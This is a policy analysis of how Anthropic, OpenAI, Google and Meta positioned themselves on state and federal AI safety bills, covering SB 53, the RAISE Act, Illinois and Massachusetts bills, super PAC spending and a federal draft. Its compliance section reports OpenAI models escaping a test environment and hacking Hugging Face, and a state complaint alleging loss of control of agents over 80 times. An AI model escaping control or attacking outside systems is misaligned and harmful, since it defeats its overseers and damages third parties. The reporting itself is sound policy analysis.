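| Safety duty | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Follow a framework that the company writes itself |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
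| Cloud companies | Must check certain customers | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's first penalty could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only after harm or an imminent risk. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company that ignores its own framework even if nobody gets hurt.

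SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is close to half of what the company had requested in July 2024. The law lets companies write their own rules and penalizes them for ignoring or lying about those rules, but it omits the more expensive half of Anthropic's plan, liability for weak protocols. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out that it creates no new liability. Existing law still lets victims sue, and a published framework could help a court decide what reasonable care looks like.

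### Who sought the late amendments

Legislators weakened SB 53 in the last weeks of the session. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, deleted independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The change to incident reporting mattered in 2026.

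The committee said these changes addressed opponents' concerns but did not say who had asked for which. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office and not in public. The headline of a Politico story that KQED linked to referred to apparent input from OpenAI and others. The trade groups thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in frameworks, so they probably wanted at least that change.

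The final law's 15-day deadline for incident reports and lighter treatment of contractors also resemble requests that Anthropic made in 2024, though this does not show that Anthropic lobbied for them again in 2025. But the company's 2025 letter also praised SB 53 for protecting employees who report substantial dangers, the kind of whistleblower protection it had asked legislators to remove from SB 1047. Accepting that protection is better evidence of principle than supporting a requirement to publish documents that Anthropic already published.

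### What the endorsement cost Anthropic

Suppose, using invented figures, that a full safety programme costs $20 million a year, as before, and that Anthropic already spends $19 million on one. The law then costs Anthropic $1 million a year and a rival with no programme $20 million. It removes the $19 million a year advantage that the rival had from being less careful.

Anthropic called this "a level playing field", while a critic could call it raising rivals' costs. But $19 million is too little to drive a company with billions in revenue out of the market, and the law exempts small companies from the expensive duties. Most large rivals also had programmes already. Transformer noted that every major frontier company except Meta had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires similar documents but not full publication. The burden test therefore provides little evidence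 that Anthropic wanted to exclude rivals, and not much more that it was making a sacrifice. Because c was close to zero in the model of endorsement, a self-interested company could have endorsed the bill too.

The larger potential burden is losing the freedom to stop these practices. Anthropic told legislators that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. When it published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law prevents companies from "quietly" abandoning these commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

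SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop a practice quietly. A company might find that following its framework would delay its next model by a month and cost it $300 million in profit. Without the law, it could drop the practice and risk some embarrassment. Under SB 53, it could break its framework and risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or legally rewrite the framework and publish its reasons. Either option would cost far less than $300 million, so the law restrains the company mainly through publicity.

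Anthropic also limited how much it was binding itself by keeping two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company says the voluntary policy may go beyond what the law requires. If it does, Anthropic can withdraw those additional commitments without breaking SB 53.

Breaking with the rest of the industry also put Anthropic's reputation and federal business at risk. Dario Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", and said this was part of why he liked the exemption for smaller companies. David Sacks accused it of doing so the next month. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. Amodei did not mention the risk to federal business in the interview, and Anthropic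 may not have expected such a strong reaction from the White House.

OpenAI, Google and Meta already followed many of the same practices, though, and none of them endorsed the bill before it passed. If an endorsement required so little of a company, one might expect them to have offered one as well. Three explanations are compatible with what the companies did. Anthropic may have had more to gain, because it markets itself as the safety-minded company. It may have cared more about the law, or the others may have placed a higher value on being able to change their practices.

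The timing makes the endorsement weaker evidence of principled support. Anthropic announced it in the last week of the session, after the main amendments and after the Senate had unanimously passed an earlier version. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticized SB 1047, had told Transformer there was about a 75 percent chance that Newsom would sign by the end of September. The endorsement could still have influenced a governor who had vetoed the previous bill. But nobody had yet asked Anthropic to accept a stricter version, and when Amodei said the bill could go further, there was little time left to change it.

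### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI never formally opposed SB 53. Four weeks before Anthropic endorsed the bill, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane, wrote to Newsom without naming it. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency.

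OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI. Under its own proposal, it would have satisfied California's law as soon as it completed either step. The public would have seen less, because companies make their disclosures under the EU rules privately to a government agency. A federal agreement might have contained almost anything, since Lehane set no minimum terms.

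Companies reasonably object to filing the same information several times, and SB 53 partly addresses this. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule instead, but only if that rule is at least as strict. OpenAI's proposal lacked that condition, so it could have weakened the law as well as reducing duplication.

Critics also questioned whether the letter was candid. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, called the company's stance "very disingenuous" because it had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation. He suspected it simply wanted fewer bills. Lehane also warned about burdens on startups, which the bill largely exempted, and described OpenAI as a non-profit, although the non-profit controlled a large for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) repeated both points when it announced the letter, adding, "Large firms can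 absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

OpenAI's Jason Kwon later said that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonizing it with other standards. That accurately describes OpenAI's formal position, but the one change it publicly requested would have exempted it from most of the law, and Fortune reported in 2026 that the company had lobbied against the bill.

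### Meta, Google and their trade associations

After SB 53 became law, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The statement came too late to affect whether the bill passed, so it is very weak evidence of Meta's motives. The Future of Life Institute records no public stance from Meta before passage and none from xAI, although Elon Musk had endorsed the stricter SB 1047. For Google, it lists only the opposition of TechNet, a trade group that represents the company.

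The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, took an "oppose unless amended" position on the bill, as did TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber of Progress, another tech industry group, opposed the bill outright. Meta was therefore paying dues to the CCIA while it opposed a bill that Meta later praised as law. Google avoided openly contradicting the CCIA because it took no public position of its own. As with SB 1047, either company could have publicly disagreed with the association.

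The associations made a weak argument that existing law already protected employees who raise concerns about AI safety. Newsom's experts had pointed out that many whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, while a company can do something dangerous that no law forbids. The associations' objection that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error was stronger, though that is the maximum and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

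Their opposition also fits poorly with the Chamber of Commerce's argument against SB 1047, which cited its members' voluntary safety commitments. Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning such commitments into law, so it should have required little extra of companies that meant to keep them. The opposition suggests that they wanted to remain free to break their promises, or at least feared, as a sincere company could, that a prosecutor would interpret vague promises more strictly than they did.

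### OpenAI's subpoenas to the bill's supporters

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. He described the visit on X in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and that the requests covered documents about SB 53. He accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

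Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. He called the subpoena a routine step for a group that had gotten involved in the case. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said he had received a similarly broad demand, although his group had not joined the lawsuit. NBC News later counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that what the company was doing "doesn't seem great".

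OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask Encode about money from Musk. Its demand for an advocate's messages to legislators about a state bill is much harder to explain, unless it suspected that Musk was also behind the campaign for the bill. The subpoenas are hard to reconcile with Kwon's description of OpenAI as having only offered comments, though they don't prove that it wanted to defeat SB 53.

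### The first year of compliance

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had its compliance framework ready by then. The framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk that an AI system might sabotage its users or escape control.

The first public accusation under the law came in February, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework seemed to require special safeguards against misbehaviour for such models. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that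 ability. The dispute shows how a company can reduce its burden by interpreting the rules it wrote, and why a company might worry about turning loosely worded promises into law.

In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework and promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). By September the Midas Project had alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. The group is not neutral, since it had supported SB 53 and received one of OpenAI's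 subpoenas. Still, anyone can check whether the tiers are missing, and OpenAI did not explain in its reply why they were.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Wiener now says choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

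In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, warned that the cost of complying could create a moat against newer competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

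This request was a real change from OpenAI's letter a year earlier, and the new duties would be expensive. OpenAI said its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But like Anthropic in 2025, it was asking the state to require something it had already begun to do. It also urgently needed to repair its reputation, because California's attorney general opened a formal investigation that same month. The request is only modest evidence of principle, though it is stronger evidence than a general call for regulation because it names specific duties.

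The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

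SB 53 forbids a large developer to ignore its own policies, but the caption of the state's complaint against OpenAI cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws may offer broader remedies. The state is asking the court to change how OpenAI operates and to take away profits from practices the state calls risky, whereas SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026.

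## Stricter state bills and the money spent over them

Anthropic gave up very little by endorsing California's SB 53, so the endorsement could not show whether it would support a stricter bill. New York's legislature had already passed one, and legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts have since proposed others. Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about these bills more and more openly. AI companies, their investors and their executives have also spent large sums on elections, including a congressional primary in which the author of New York's bill ran.

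### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The original text required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and share those protocols with the authorities, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The text also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like a provision in SB 1047. An early version also required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was removed.

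Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, on the condition that legislators rewrite it the following year. Such changes, called chapter amendments in New York, can be technical or can seriously weaken a law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul's opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had written a quite different bill, and legislators won back only part of it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

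| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a large developer | Based on compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

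The figures for the revenue limit and fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The San Francisco Public Press considers the amended law nearly identical to California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds some important differences, including rules on disclosing who owns a developer and on regulatory oversight. The shorter reporting deadline also matters, but a company that complied with SB 53 would have had little new to do.

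The AI Alliance, which includes Meta and IBM, told legislators in June 2025 that the bill was "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. An advertising campaign against it reached more than two million people, and *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that universities joined tech companies in opposing it. OpenAI pressed Hochul to match California's law instead of exceeding it, according to Terms.Law (2026). Anthropic neither fought nor endorsed the stronger bill. After the June vote, Jack Clark wrote that the company had no official position and that he worried about how broad the bill was.

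*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that both companies expressed support when Hochul signed the bill. She had already negotiated the terms, so their support could hardly affect the outcome, and it came after the bill had been softened in a way OpenAI had asked for. At most, Anthropic can be credited with accepting a 72-hour deadline like the one it had asked California to lengthen in 2024.

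### Liability and audits in Illinois

OpenAI's first choice in Illinois was a bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published a safety plan would not be liable for such a disaster unless it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) notes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

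Oddly, the protection would have shielded a developer from ordinary lawsuits if its carelessness killed 150 people, but not if it killed 50. It would also have been worth a lot of money. If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of negligently causing $5 billion in damage (the figures are invented), the bill would have saved it $5 million a year in expected damages, in return for publishing the kind of documents OpenAI already published.

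OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. One could defend some limit on liability for very rare disasters, since there may be no insurer willing to cover them. Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957 for that reason, but it also required them to carry insurance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that the approach in SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". The bill does badly on the burden test because it would have left its main corporate backer with lower costs than under existing law.

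Anthropic announced in April that it opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because reckless developers would still have been liable. It supported SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans, set up an incident reporting system, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would have added to Anthropic's costs, but the clause on children would probably have cost OpenAI more, because Anthropic requires its users to be adults while OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT.

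Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on July 6. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse the bill. OpenAI endorsed it in mid-May, while legislators were still preparing to advance it.

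OpenAI deserves some credit for this. California had dropped its own audit requirement the year before, and in February the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules. Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework and the law's disclosure duties, so the audits could embarrass OpenAI more than most companies. But the auditors do not have to judge whether a model is dangerous.

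### Outside evaluators in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate went further in July 2026, when it added AI provisions to an economic development bill. The main provisions of the amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 180 days and hire an auditor once a year to check compliance, much as in Illinois. They would also require developers to pay for an independent evaluation of the models themselves at least every 120 days.

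The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents. It would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. It would also say whether it disagreed with anything in the company's own report. A public version would follow within 30 days. The company could not make payment depend on the result. Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI.

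Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill on August 18 and 19 and asked them to copy Illinois instead. It later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*.

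OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. The Massachusetts bill sets a schedule for evaluations but does not make any release wait for one. Repeated evaluations would, however, take up the safety staff's time, which might delay some releases indirectly.

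Google objected that no testing standards exist yet. The amendment's terms partly support this objection. Evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish standards, and those standards would cover who may act as an evaluator, not which tests to run. Early evaluations might therefore be hard to compare. The public could still learn from them when a qualified outsider with full access thought a company was understating a risk.

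Google's trade association had used a similar argument against a much milder text. In a July 1 letter (CCIA and SIIA, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and another industry group opposed a version that required only the annual compliance audit. They wanted Massachusetts to first study whether credible auditors existed, as Virginia was doing. They also warned about the burden on small businesses and startups, although the audit applied only to large frontier developers. The associations therefore opposed the bill before the Senate made it stricter, and they raised an objection to audits that OpenAI had dropped in Illinois.

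The table gives each company's known position. Google and Meta share a column because they mostly acted through associations.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | No position in June 2025, support in December | Asked for a match with California, then supported it in December 2025 | Meta's AI Alliance called it "unworkable" in June 2025 |
| Illinois, SB 3444 | Opposed in April 2026 | Backed by April 2026 | None known |
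| Illinois, SB 3261 | Backed by April 2026 | None known | None known |
| Illinois, SB 315 | First major AI company to endorse | Endorsed in mid-May 2026 | None known |
| Massachusetts | Supported by August 2026 | Opposed in August 2026 | Google opposed by September 2026; the CCIA, to which both belong, opposed the earlier text in July |

Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill is better evidence of principle than anything it did over SB 53. The outcome was undecided, no other large developer had joined it, and the bill would regularly give outsiders a chance to contradict the company in public. Anthropic's support is also consistent with Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2024 that stricter rules might make sense within a few years.

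Two self-interested explanations remain. Anthropic already published risk reports, so part of the requirement would cost it little. And a published evaluation hurts a company more if its safety work is worse than its rivals'. If Anthropic expects to compare well, the evaluations would advertise its safety work, partly at its competitors' expense. Workers in Spence's model buy education for much the same reason. Anthropic's advantage would come from actually being safer, which is hardly what critics mean by rent-seeking. But its support would then be profitable, and so weaker evidence of what it would do at a loss.

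It may never have to comply. The House had passed its version 148 to 2 with no AI provisions, and a committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the two bills since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the committee was still negotiating in early December and that the bill dies unless it finishes by January 5.

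### Raising the bar or copying the neighbours

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state lobbying, says the company looks for bills that raise the safety standard for the most capable systems. He told WIRED that the transparency laws of 2025 were an important start, but that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient". If each state goes a little beyond the last, companies that operate nationally have to meet the strictest standard.

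OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". In *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026), Chris Lehane says he wants several large states to pass matching laws to create a national standard without Congress. His model is data privacy, where tech lobbyists got many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy advocates considered those laws a gift to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations.

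Lehane said OpenAI had got involved because California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and the question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. A company trying to forestall stricter laws would reason in the same way, and so might one that wanted good laws and knew it could not write them alone. He also said that government involvement would give the public confidence in AI, which recalls Philip Morris's hope that regulation would make the company respectable.

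A good public argument for matching laws is that companies can spend money on safety that they would otherwise spend on lawyers, and regulators can learn from each other's cases. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned of "policy creep" and criticized a "performative or virtue signaling approach". Lehane's argument that states lack the expertise for technical reviews is fair for some biological and cyber risks, although in Massachusetts private evaluators would do the reviews, not state officials.

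But the desire for uniformity doesn't explain why OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois. If Massachusetts passed its bill, they could all copy that instead, and companies would still have a single standard. So OpenAI must also care how strict the standard is. To its credit, it has come to accept a stricter one. In 2025 it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a federal agreement, and by July 2026 Lehane was listing independent audits among the essential parts of a state law. OpenAI seems to accept a stricter rule once it is close to passing in a large state and to resist the next one. A company that mainly wants to limit regulation would behave this way, though a company that sincerely believes in gradual, uniform rules might behave much the same way for a while. If Massachusetts passes its bill, we can see whether OpenAI accepts regular evaluations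 as essential too or tries to have them repealed.

Anthropic's strategy also has drawbacks. Laws that keep exceeding one another will differ in their definitions and deadlines, and a medium-sized developer will find this harder to manage than Anthropic does. A company hoping to exclude rivals might like that, but the motive is weak because these laws have high revenue thresholds, so the companies they cover are the ones best able to pay for compliance.

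### Super PACs and the race Alex Bores lost

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from companies, unions and individuals and spend them to campaign for or against candidates. It cannot give the money to a candidate or coordinate its advertising with one, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against Leading the Future, says it copies Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars, often on attack ads that did not mention cryptocurrency. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's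 leaders, came from Fairshake.

On the other side, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action in two donations, the second in late July 2026. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, calls the group a super PAC, but Anthropic described it in February as a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can take part in politics and generally does not have to name its donors. Anthropic announced its first gift publicly, so we know where much of the money came from.

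The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future targeted one of the candidates, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting him, and Earle puts total spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups at $10 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, in June 2026.

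Money came in on both sides, and people choose a congressman for many reasons, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation or that the attacks decided the race. But Leading the Future might consider its money well spent even if it changed few votes, because legislators in other states who are thinking of sponsoring an AI bill will have noticed what happened to Bores.

Andreessen Horowitz explains its opposition to bills like his in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, arguing that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. It objects that state laws impose costs far outside the state and burden even small developers. The first objection is reasonable, since no company is likely to train a separate model for New York. The second applies poorly to the RAISE Act, which put its main duties on large developers.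 The firm also invests in AI companies, so its principles and its financial interest both favor this position.

Critics say the same of Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic says it wants guardrails for a dangerous technology. Its political spending matches its public position, so it passes the consistency test on this point, but a company trying to exclude rivals would pass too.

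OpenAI's case is more awkward. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Lehane's work in the states with Brockman's support for Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants federal law to override state laws. Both efforts could lead to a single, fairly mild national standard, so they are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI's public support for the RAISE Act is harder to reconcile with its president's funding of attacks on Bores, who wrote it. Leading the Future was already targeting Bores while his original, stricter bill was under consideration, but it continued after the governor signed the weaker version.

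The money was Brockman's own, and OpenAI is not responsible for everything its executives do with their wealth. The same rule should apply to Anthropic. Earle mentions that one of its directors, the Netflix founder Reed Hastings, and his wife have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years, and that should not be counted with Anthropic's $40 million. But Brockman is president of OpenAI and has a large financial stake in it, so his donations are at least some evidence of what one of its leaders wants. OpenAI could have said that it disagreed with the attacks on Bores, and Google and Meta could have said that they disagreed with their trade associations when those groups fought SB 53.

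### What the sums can show

The companies' spending on federal lobbying has also risen quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to CNBC figures cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Given the growth since the first quarter, Anthropic must have spent about $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI about $2.2 million.

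POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly $4.7 million in the same quarter of 2025. It puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, around half of it spent in the first nine months of 2026. POGO evidently counts more spending than CNBC does, because the growth rate it reports implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while CNBC's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million.

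These totals do not show what the companies asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and the totals do not separate money spent seeking defence contracts from money spent on safety bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That can't be right, because Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action alone are about twenty times what it spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

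A donation does reveal roughly how much the donor thinks an outcome is worth. If someone spends x to raise the chance of an outcome by p, and does so for the sake of that outcome, its value V to them must satisfy

V ≥ x/p

Suppose Anthropic believed its $40 million would raise the chance of getting the laws it wants by 5 percentage points (an invented figure). Those laws would then have to be worth at least $800 million to it to justify the spending. If it expected an increase of only 1 point, they would have to be worth at least $4 billion.

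V can consist of profit, public benefit or both, and the size of the donation does not help to separate them, because we can't rule out that the laws would earn Anthropic $800 million. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and for a company of that size even a small shift in market share or in large customers' trust could be worth that much. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments could gain far more than it has spent if states stopped passing AI laws.

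The two sides' spending also partly cancels out, which is the kind of waste Tullock described. When two donors fight over the same law, each may spend mainly because the other does, and both can spend a great deal without changing the odds much. Some of Anthropic's $40 million may therefore be a response to how much Leading the Future had raised, and Anthropic might not have spent that part if nobody had been attacking candidates like Bores.

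## Anthropic's federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic backed the Massachusetts bill in public. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately given to a few congressional offices. Some people who had campaigned for the same state laws as Anthropic said the draft was weaker than a bill already before the House. Outsiders rarely see such documents from AI companies. Like OpenAI's lobbying paper in Brussels, the draft allows a stricter test of consistency than public statements do.

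### The three texts

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic's framework, released with the essay, is modeled on aviation safety. It would require developers of the largest models to let third parties test those models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block unsafe releases, according to the summary in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

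The FRONTIER Act came out of months of negotiation between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had earlier supported a moratorium that would have overridden most state AI laws and replaced them with almost nothing. An early version of their bill circulated in June as the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written because it overrode too many state laws. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

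Anthropic's own draft followed. A spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine and said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table compares the three texts. Its last column relies on Politico's account and on Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

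| Subject | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The government | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Grounds | The release is unsafe | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
| Evaluators | Third parties | Need a federal licence for the main assessments | Register and certify themselves |
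| Rulemaking | An agency reviews at least yearly which companies are covered | Commerce sets minimum standards for safety frameworks and evaluators | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State laws | States keep an important role | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Much the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

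### Who may block a model, and on what proof

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order without first holding a hearing, based on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The order can halt a model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.

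Courts cannot hear an ordinary challenge until the Secretary issues a final order, but they can hear constitutional claims before then. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A judge can set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the judge sees the danger differently. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day.

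So a company could lose about six weeks of sales before any judge examined the facts. If the model earned $100 million a day (an invented figure), the company could lose up to $4.5 billion.

Anthropic's draft reverses the order by requiring Commerce to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, Hashim reports, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

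The grounds are also narrower in Anthropic's draft. Both texts require a risk of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

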